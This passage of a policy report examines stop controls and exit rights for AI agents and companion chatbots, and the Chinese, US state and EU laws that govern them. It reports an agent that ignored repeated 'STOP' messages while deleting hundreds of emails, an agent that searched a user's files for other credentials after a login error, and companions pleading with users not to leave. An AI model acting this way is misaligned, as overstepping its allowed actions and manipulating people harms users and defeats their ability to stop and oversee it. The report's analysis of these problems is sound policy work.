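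The gaps don't clearly follow commercial motives either. The code for n8n and Alibaba's MobileAgent is public, so a technically skilled user can run either one on their own machine and shut it down there. Developers may leave out a stop button just because they spent their time on other features. That is still a kind of commercial choice, because features help sell a product and buyers may not ask about a stop button until they need one.

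### The inbox that an agent kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting emails anyway.

Screenshots reproduced by Willison show that Yue wrote "Do not do that" to the agent at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to intervene physically.

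Yue explained that the same instructions had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room for the conversation and compressed the earlier part (known as compaction), losing her instruction to wait. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive.

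Compaction explains why the agent lost the instruction to wait, but not why it kept going after three new messages. Stopping an agent by messaging it is unreliable because the messages go to the same model that is doing the work, which may misread them or not process them until later. A proper stop control ends the process or cuts off its access regardless of how the model responds.

The case is weak evidence about commercial incentives. OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers, and its developers had nothing to gain from deleting Yue's email. But the case does show that a stop control can fail without a commercial motive.

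### Standing permissions outlast the task

The quickest way to get rid of an annoying prompt is often to click "don't ask again". By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic, the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed almost any command.

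An agent can use access left over from one task to carry out another. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident records, an agent got a login error and began searching the user's files for other credentials, which might have been meant for a different job. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that did more than expected while staying within the workspace they had permission to use.

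Writing rules in advance may also protect people less than they expect. Among the first 94 participants in the permission experiment, those who wrote their own rules blocked a share of overreach 25 percentage points lower than those who reviewed actions as they came up. The rule-writing group had only 16 people, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the larger sample gave a similar result.

Users create most of these permissions themselves, and at least one seller has limited them. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, because they would let commands skip its check. A company could plausibly benefit if Ruth never withdraws a permission, because the assistant is more useful with it and she would have to connect her mailbox again to switch to a rival. But there seems to be no research on whether companies make permissions harder to withdraw than to grant.

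A company could also make approval permanent automatically after a user has given it repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. If Ruth's assistant stopped asking for permission after she approved fifty requests in a row, it might be treating her tiredness as consent.

### Dependence makes stopping costly

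A stop button that works perfectly is of little use to someone who would lose too much by pressing it. In the worked example, Ruth loses nothing by stopping a run. Suppose instead that stopping leaves her 5 worse off because she then has to do the task by hand. She still stops the bad runs, but her expected gain falls to 7 − 0.3 × 5 = +5.5. If stopping leaves her more than 20 worse off, she is better off letting even a bad run finish, and the control is worth nothing to her.

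Some businesses already rely on agents for routine work. One team at Adobe uses an agent system to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. If Adobe stopped the system, people would have to take over and might find the work harder than before. Mitchell and colleagues review research suggesting that extended use of automation can weaken the skills people need to supervise it or take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Much of the evidence on AI agents is recent or self-reported, so it is unclear how fast these skills fade or how well training can preserve them.

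*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because it could disrupt their daily operations. The article is about a much larger switch than Ruth's, but a fallback plan would also make stopping a single agent less disruptive.

British regulators are worried that people could become dependent on one supplier. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that people may find it hard to move an agent's "memory" of them to a rival. The DRCF, a forum of four regulators, thinks the risk of customers being locked in "could be significant". Both describe what might happen as agents spread, and neither reports measurements.

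People come to depend on tools because they are useful, even when the seller uses no tricks. Adobe, too, would struggle without email. The seller's incentive shows more clearly in whether it makes stopping less disruptive. It could let customers export an agent's memory and instructions, or hand over half-finished work in a form that a person can continue. Either step would make the stop control more useful, but would also make it easier for customers to leave.

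### What pushes companies towards better controls

Business customers can demand control in ways that Ruth can't. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and teams, it left the mode off by default for large organisations so that their administrators could review the change. Administrators can also switch it off for everyone in their organisation. Individual subscribers had a week's notice of the change, though they too could go back to manual approval.

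Other companies sell control as a feature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action, or hand it back so that the person can change the details before it goes ahead. It finds that the major agent platforms have independently moved towards this kind of structured oversight.

But business demand has not solved the problem everywhere. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four agents, three of which were business platforms. Business customers also want speed. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of permission prompts that they had begun to bypass the checks entirely.

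Accidents can also cost a seller more than it saves with a weak control. In the worked example, leaving out the control earns the company an extra 30 cents per run, and 30% of runs go badly. If each customer is worth $200 in future income, the company loses money by leaving out the control when more than one bad run in 200 drives a customer away. Because this threshold is low, the incentive to weaken controls can disappear when customers notice the harm, blame the agent and can easily leave. It is stronger when the harm is hard to trace, or when leaving means giving up two years of memory and connected accounts. Obstacles to closing an account can therefore reduce the pressure on a company to provide a good stop button.

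There is little direct evidence of how much business the makers of agents lose because of accidents. The CMA reasonably calls trust "a competitive asset", but it offers this as advice to companies, not as a finding about their sales.

Legal liability adds to the pressure in some cases. In Britain, the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking consumer law, and the law firm Ashurst notes that this applies whether people or AI systems carry out the practice. It is less clear who pays when an agent makes an ordinary mistake. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper by the legal scholar Christoph Busch for the European think tank CERRE, finds that when an agent buys the wrong product, existing EU rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss between the customer, the agent's provider and the shop. If the customer bears the loss, the provider has less reason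 to prevent it, unless the law requires a stop function anyway.

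## What do current laws say about stopping an AI system?

Hardly any law requires a stop control on a personal AI agent. The European Union's AI Act requires one for the systems it classes as high-risk, but Ruth's assistant isn't among them. Lawmakers have paid more attention to AI companions. Since July 2026, companion services in China have had to let users of any age leave a conversation without obstruction. American states first required reminders that a chatbot is not human, and nearly all of their stronger rules protect only minors.

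### China's rule on leaving a conversation

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer continuing emotional interaction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft left unclear whether this covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, and tools for education and research, unless they also involve continuing emotional interaction.

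Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). When a user asks to leave, whether by using the window's controls, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must promptly stop the service and must not continue the conversation to keep the user there.

This would seem to forbid even the mild "before you go" hint that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. It is less clear what counts as asking to leave. A provider might argue that only a fixed command such as "exit" counts, and that "gtg" is just part of the conversation.

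The Measures also protect users in other ways:

- After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind users to watch their time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this duty only for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text applies it to everyone.
- Users can copy and delete their chat histories, which makes it easier to close an account.
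- Providers may not make addiction, or replacing users' social lives, a goal of the service.
- Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives at all.

The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order the provider to stop offering the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules, such as by removing them. For a popular app, a shutdown or removal is a much bigger threat than the fine. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

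### American states start with reminders

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must tell users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violations, but users can't sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

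The notice is relevant to ending a session only because it interrupts the session. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would see the notice once a day, and it does not have to mention stopping.

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

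An earlier draft of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Neither requirement is in the final law. CalMatters (2025) reports that child safety advocates turned against the bill because they thought it conceded too much to the industry. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, opposed the bill at first but later supported it.

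### Newer laws target manipulation, but only of minors

Washington State's AI companion law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operators to notify all users at least every three hours that the companion is not human. If the operator knows the user is a minor, or aims the companion at minors, it must give the notice every hour and take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques".

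Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), these techniques include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account. They also include discouraging breaks and asking for purchases as a way to keep the relationship going. Violating the law also violates the state's consumer protection act, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) notes that individuals can sue. Oregon has also restricted manipulative engagement, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with SB 243 won't be enough in either state.

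California enacted another law on the subject in September 2026. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. From 1 July 2027, operators that allow minors must limit minors' use to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications. Only a parent can change these defaults. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents can sue. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

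The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has some odd effects on exit:

- It deletes SB 243's break reminder for minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and the bill sets a later date only for the replacement, so minors may have neither the old reminder nor the new time limits for the first half of 2027.
- An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children. Some adults may therefore get time limits that lawmakers never meant for them.
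- After a credible suicide threat or serious self-harm, the operator may have to keep records of a child's conversations for at least three years, and it can't delete the account during that time. This may preserve evidence for the family, but it also prevents the child from closing the account.

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits 12 broad categories of companion features for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A summary of the bill by the law firm Fox Rothschild lists flattery, emotional appeals and simulated companionship among the prohibited features. By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, but there was no federal one.

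### Which replies to a goodbye would be illegal?

Suppose that in January 2027 a 16-year-old and a 30-year-old in Seattle both say goodnight to their AI companions, and both get the reply "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Washington's law requires the operator to prevent this kind of reply to the teenager if it knows the teenager's age, but has no equivalent protection for the adult.

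The law is least clear about the tactic that worked best in the experiment, a reply such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing". This reply expresses no distress, loneliness or guilt. A court might decide that it discourages a teenager from taking a break, or that it is a manipulative technique the law doesn't list by name, but neither is certain.

New York's second law may come closer, because Fox Rothschild's list includes unprompted emotional questions and content that goes beyond a direct reply. China's rule prohibits continuing the conversation after the user has asked to leave, whatever tactic the companion uses. A company can comply by having the companion say goodbye at that point, without judging whether a sentence is manipulative.

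### The FTC's inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. Among other things, it asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. It issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

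The FTC appears to have published no findings from its inquiry as of early December 2026. The inquiry could still matter because the agency can demand information that outside researchers can't get, such as whether companies intended their companions to delay users' goodbyes. But the FTC doesn't have to publish a report, and the inquiry gives users no new rights.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

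The EU's AI Act covers adults as well as children. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

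A manipulative goodbye could easily meet the part about decisions, since the user had decided to leave and then stayed. The harm is much harder to show, because a single one delays most people only briefly. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator could argue that hundreds of these delays, or a dependence that damages someone's health, are significant. The regulator would then need evidence about long-term effects, which researchers don't yet have.

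Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban might help children and some adults, but it too requires significant harm. Neither ban gives users an easy way to leave or requires a company to stop after a user says goodbye.

### A stop button for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal right to a stop control. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, override its output and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. That last requirement fits the evidence on approval prompts fairly well. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

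Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither timetable helps Ruth. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has one of a list of sensitive uses. The list includes decisions about jobs, education, credit, policing and migration, but not friendship or moving a family dinner. A companion that infers emotions from a user's voice might count, because the list includes emotion recognition based on biometric data, but one that only reads text would not.

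If Ruth's employer used the same assistant to screen job applicants, it would probably count as high-risk. Someone at the company would then need to be able to stop it, but the applicants still couldn't. Article 14 is written for organisations that assign staff to oversee a system, but Ruth oversees her assistant alone, usually while doing something else.

There is a reasonable case for this limit. If the Act treated every consumer assistant as high-risk, developers would have to meet all its other requirements for such systems, including those on documentation and data quality, just to give Ruth a stop button. But a law could require the button alone. The harm an agent can do depends on its access as well as its purpose, and even an assistant that is only arranging a dinner can do a lot of damage if it has write access to a mailbox.

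### Objections to these laws

American companies can challenge rules on what a chatbot says as limits on free speech. Courts tend to accept a requirement to state a plain fact, such as that the chatbot isn't human, more readily than a ban on certain speech. Washington's restrictions on simulated guilt and New York's on emotional appeals are therefore at more risk than requirements to remind users that the chatbot isn't human. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does. The parties later settled.

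Limits on speech can also harm users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a separate California law that requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or bar those users. Lecher reports that the group thought the definition of "addictive" was so broad that the law would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences". A rule about what happens after a user says goodbye carries less of this risk, because the user has already chosen to end the conversation.

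Vague terms worry companies more. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that under New York's second law it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council, a New York business group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the prohibitions in an earlier version would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from using them. The group has an interest in weaker rules, but its concern is plausible, because a company that could owe $25,000 per violation may find it safer to exclude teenagers than to argue about what counts as flattery.

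Defining a companion causes similar trouble. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* observes that many bills define companions broadly, while people also use all-purpose services such as ChatGPT in companion-like ways. Dong and Wang (2026) see the same problem in China's rules and, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, call for a general definition of the key concepts together with a list of examples. But narrower wording isn't always better, because a company can use a precise list of banned tactics to work out which ones remain legal.

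Critics of disclosure rules object that users already know they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users don't know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond. Reminders are cheap to add, and regulators can easily check whether they appear. Experiments are needed to test whether they change behaviour. But reminding users that a chatbot is a machine doesn't prevent it from pleading with them a minute later.

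### Where the gaps are

The table compares the companion laws and the AI Act with the five kinds of exit. It leaves out general laws on subscriptions and privacy. "None" means the law has no specific rule.

| Exit | China | California | New York | Washington | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | All ages: no obstruction, time reminder every two hours | Minors: break reminder now, time limits from July 2027 | All ages: not-human notice. Minors: no emotional appeals from 2027 | From 2027, all ages: not-human notice. Minors: no simulated guilt or distress | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
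| Turning off a feature | Minors: parents can block characters and limit spending | Minors: notifications off by default from July 2027 | Minors: no "unsafe" features from 2027 | None | None |
| Stopping a running task | None | None | None | None | High-risk systems only |
| Cancelling a subscription | None | None | None | None | None |
| Closing an account | All ages: right to copy and delete chats | None | None | Minors: no simulated guilt or distress from 2027 | None |

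The empty row for subscriptions matters least, because easy-cancellation laws apply to chatbot subscriptions as well as newspaper ones. Privacy law also covers part of the last row. People in the EU and California can generally ask a company to delete their personal data, and they have some rights to a copy they can take elsewhere.

Adults have the weakest protection when they try to end a conversation. Outside China, they mostly get a notice telling them something they already know. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft with the first New York and California laws and finds that the American approach lets adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. That approach respects people who value their companions, but it is a poor argument for letting a companion obstruct a goodbye, since the adult has already decided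 to leave.

Current laws have almost no rules about stopping consumer agents. New York's companion law excludes systems used primarily for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, as Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains, and California and China have similar exclusions. These exclusions make sense in laws about emotional attachment. Even if Ruth's assistant were friendly enough to count as a companion, the laws would govern how it talked to her but wouldn't require a button that stops its emails or specify how easily she must be able to withdraw its standing permission to use her mailbox.

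Ruth may also want to use an agent to leave other products, such as a streaming subscription. CERRE points out that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but offers no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. It is unclear whether the consumer rules would apply if a cancellation page misled Ruth's agent into keeping the subscription.

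## What would the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act change?

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would fill some of these gaps, for adults as well as children. The Digital Fairness Act would ban manipulative interfaces, let people turn off addictive features and require a cancellation button for every online subscription. It would also let customers decide which purchases an AI agent may make without asking them first.

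The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member countries' governments, still have to take positions and can change any part of it. Companies would have 12 months to comply once the law came into force, so the rules would not apply before 2028 even if the two institutions agreed during 2027.

### Why staying would count as a decision

The act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Each country wrote its own version of that directive into national law, but the act would apply directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) justifies this change by saying it would replace 27 national regimes with one and allow the Commission to enforce consumer law itself in some cases. Like the directive, the act would cover any company that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the company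 is based.

EU law on unfair practices is largely about whether a practice leads consumers to take a "transactional decision", such as buying something, that they would not otherwise have taken. Under Article 3(3) of the proposal, continuing to use a service would also count as one (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

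Under Article 3(3), a user's choice to stay on a free app for ten more minutes would count as a commercial decision, even if she has paid nothing and signed nothing. A company that persuaded her to stay could therefore not argue that there was no commercial decision to distort. This matters most for apps funded by advertising, because they earn money from those ten minutes. The legal scholars Sibony and colleagues call the provision a clarification, since this reading of the directive had already emerged over the years.

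The Commission also counts lost time in its estimate of the act's benefits. Its impact assessment found that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per person in the EU, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The figure covers the whole package, including rules on influencers and video games, so making products easier to leave would account for only part of it.

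### The ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that fall under consumer or data protection law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 10 would apply to every company with an online interface. The ban would therefore cover a newspaper's cancellation page and a companion app's deletion screen.

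An annex to the proposal lists practices that would be illegal in all circumstances. Ten of its 62 entries are dark patterns, according to Dolejš's Czech trade press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Several of these directly affect how easily people can leave a service. The act would ban companies from repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision, deliberately complicating a refusal, or presenting refusal of an offer as the wrong choice.

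A regulator who finds a blacklisted practice doesn't have to show that it changed anyone's behaviour. Amazon, for example, used its Iliad pages to ask departing Prime members three times whether they would rather keep their membership. Under the blacklist, a European regulator would mainly have to decide whether three requests count as repeated attempts to reverse a decision.

The Commission could extend the list of dark patterns without going back to Parliament. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but think it should cover the whole blacklist, since sellers invent new tricks offline too. They also call the act's title a misnomer because it would govern ordinary shops as well. A post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal dispute over how far the power can go, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

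### An off switch for addictive features

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the Digital Fairness Act and a separate proposal to protect children online as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal's summary lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" among these features.

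Companies would have to let users turn such features off. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that this duty applies if a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. The second condition matters for chatbots because they can learn to keep users from leaving without anyone at the company intending it. It also means that a regulator would not have to prove the company's intent from internal documents.

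Article 17 would change little for some products, such as Netflix, which already lets subscribers turn off autoplay. It also might not help people who want to remove an AI button from WhatsApp, because a feature can be unwanted without encouraging compulsive use.

### Free trials, renewals and cancellation

Stanciuc describes four rules on subscriptions:

- A free trial could not turn into a paid plan unless the customer actively accepted.
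- Companies would have to send reminders about renewals.
- Customers could cancel online in a few clicks, using a termination button.
- Customers would keep a right to reach a human.

The termination button would give the whole EU something like the button Germany already requires. The rule on free trials is more ambitious, because it would end the type of negative option that turned Ruth's free week into two years of payments. How much it helps depends on when customers have to agree to pay. If a company could get that agreement on the day the trial starts, it would only have to add a tick box, and people who forget about trials would be no better off.

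If customers had to agree to pay when a trial ends, companies would lose the payments of those who forget to cancel. They might also gain customers, since automatic renewal discouraged many readers from signing up in Miller and colleagues' newspaper experiment.

The act would stop companies from starting a paid subscription at the end of a trial just because the person didn't cancel. Once someone has accepted a subscription, it could still renew automatically, with a reminder.

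### How much an AI agent may buy

Articles 26 and 27 would create the first EU rules for automated systems that make contracts on a consumer's behalf. The proposal defines such a system as software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. Dolejš reports that this definition is separate from the AI Act's, and the law firm Bristows thinks it could therefore also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

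When customers first use an agent, they would have to choose one of three levels of autonomy:

1. The agent asks them to confirm every contract.
2. It asks them to confirm only certain kinds of contract, depending on criteria they set, such as a maximum price or how long their choice remains valid.
3. It makes contracts without asking.

Customers could change their choice at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to tell them basic facts such as the price and who the seller is.

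A customer who limits how long a choice stays valid gives the agent a standing permission that expires by itself. This would be better than permissions that last until someone remembers to withdraw them. The customer also has to choose actively, so a company couldn't make full autonomy the default.

But these rules cover contracts, which are only part of what an agent does. Ruth's assistant makes a contract when it books a restaurant that charges a deposit, but not when it emails fourteen relatives about the wrong Saturday. Changing the setting also might not stop a task that is already running, so it would be a poor substitute for a stop control.

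The first level could also protect customers less than it seems to, because people tend to click through approval requests. They may be more careful when each request shows a price, but someone who approves twenty small purchases a day could easily stop reading the requests.

Christoph Busch, the legal scholar who wrote CERRE's paper on agents, considers these articles the most innovative part of the proposal, according to Dolejš. The Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work, so he isn't a neutral observer.

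### Circumvention and fines

Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's chapter on digital fairness. A company that provided an off switch for endless scrolling but reset it after every update would probably break this rule. Under Article 5, any breach of that chapter would automatically be an unfair practice, so regulators wouldn't need to argue about how it affected consumers.

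The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements that affect much of the EU. When national authorities handle a cross-border case, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had a turnover of €1 billion worldwide and €250 million in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million, while a national maximum could be as low as €10 million.

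Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, notes that the Commission's role in enforcement depends on a separate reform it proposed at the same time. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, see the act as an important update that could work if authorities enforce it consistently. Many German websites lack the compulsory cancellation button, which supports their point about enforcement.

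### Should addictive features start switched off?

The main dispute is whether attention-maximising features should be off by default. The Commission considered requiring this for all users. According to Domínguez de Olazábal's account of the impact assessment, the Commission rejected the option partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. EDRi had asked for the stricter option nine months earlier in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026). She objects that an off switch makes users responsible for protecting themselves against features that companies design, test and profit from. She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred such features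 to be opt-in. The figure covers only respondents who already wanted action, so it is a weak guide to what Europeans in general think.

She fears a repeat of what happened with cookie banners. EU privacy law requires websites to get consent for tracking, and many companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law. Confusing off switches could likewise frustrate users and give companies a reason to ask for weaker rules.

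The comparison is useful, but it may also support the other side. Cookie banners annoy people by interrupting them. An off switch can be placed in the settings, where it interrupts no one but few people will look for it. If features were off by default, companies would have a strong reason to ask users to turn them on, which could produce more banners. The blacklist might limit repeated requests, but perhaps not the first one.

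One reason for rejecting the stricter option is that some people like autoplay, and it is reasonable not to make all of them search for a setting. The other reason, disruption to business models, is weaker because those models are part of the problem. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. If so, a law that avoids disrupting those businesses would probably not change the designs very much.

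### Objections from the other side

Other critics think the act goes too far. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that "addictive design" is a made-up category. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that such design features cause addiction. It also considers the definition circular, and argues that if a feature is addictive because it leads to "excessive" use, books and television might qualify.

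ITIF is right about the diagnosis, but people don't need one to reasonably want an off switch. They might want to turn off autoplay just because it keeps them up late. The complaint about circularity is stronger. The named examples are important because Article 17 would be hard to apply if neither companies nor regulators knew how much use was excessive.

Before the Commission published the text of the Digital Fairness Act, lawyers at the Irish firm A&L Goodbody warned that the law might be unnecessary or partly duplicate existing rules, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ALG questions need for fresh EU digital law* (2026). They also thought it contradicted the Commission's promise to simplify regulation.

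Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design, but draws the opposite conclusion because the practices have spread anyway. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* attributes their spread to years of litigation over whether harm was "significant" enough or manipulation "material" enough. That argument supports the blacklist more than the general ban in Article 10, because under the ban regulators would still have to argue about much the same words.

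Companies may have a better reason to complain about the timing. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 12 months is short for a law that would require interface changes across the whole consumer internet.

### A companion that pleads with an adult

Suppose a 30-year-old in Lyon tells her AI companion that she is going to bed. It replies, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave," and she stays for another ten minutes. If the act applies as proposed, her staying is a transactional decision under Article 3(3), even if the app is free.

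Article 10 is then the most promising rule for a regulator. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, its wording does not require significant harm. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would be useful evidence because, in it, pleas like this one kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did.

The company could argue that 26 seconds is not a material distortion. It is unclear whether this would matter, because the word "otherwise" in Article 10 could mean either that manipulation must also have a material effect or that manipulation is enough by itself. The company could also argue that a sentence the model writes during a chat is content and not part of the interface. That argument seems weak for an app that consists mostly of conversation, but a court would have to decide.

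If the Act judged designs by their effect on users, it would cover the mild "before you go" hint more easily than the plea, since the hint kept people for longer. Washington's law lists guilt and distress, so it would be more likely to miss the hint.

The blacklist probably wouldn't cover a single plea. If the woman says goodnight again and the companion pleads again, the company may be repeatedly trying to make her reverse a decision. This could happen often, since many people in the experiment had to say more than once that they wanted to go. But the entry might apply only to refusing an offer, not to ending a chat.

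Article 17 would help her only if the AI interactions it covers include pleas like this. A regulator would have to link delaying one goodbye to encouraging compulsive use, and that link is not obvious. If the article did apply, she could turn the pleas off, but only if she knew the setting existed. The company might then argue that anyone who left the pleas on had accepted them. Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to clarify how Articles 10 and 17 fit together so that companies can't use an off switch to defend manipulation.

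Her circumstances could strengthen the case, because Article 5(3) would let regulators judge a practice from the point of view of people made vulnerable by a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not, even though it is a common reason for using a companion and the user may well have told the companion about it.

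The law would be clearer if a customer were cancelling her subscription. Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines a company's duty to offer easy cancellation, and a companion that begged her to stay after she pressed the termination button could be doing that. If she instead told the companion in the chat that she was cancelling, as the researchers who tested Nomi did, a regulator would first have to decide whether the duty begins then or only when she presses the button.

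## Which other remedies could work, and what is the evidence?

Among remedies other than cancellation buttons and bans on manipulation, changing the default has the strongest evidence. Reminders do little unless they reach people when they can act on them, and data transfers mostly help people who have already decided to leave. AI agents can now cancel subscriptions for their owners, but dark patterns often misled them in tests, and some companies block them. New duties could change how companies train their chatbots, but there is hardly any evidence yet on how well they would work.

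### Starting with features switched off

If addictive features started switched off, which the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would not require, inertia would protect the user.

Experiments with cookie banners show how large the effect of defaults can be. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested consent notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that if every box started unticked, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would agree to third-party cookies. Many people leave the boxes as they find them, so this low opt-in rate doesn't mean that nearly everyone objects to the cookies. A low opt-out rate is an equally poor guide to what people want.

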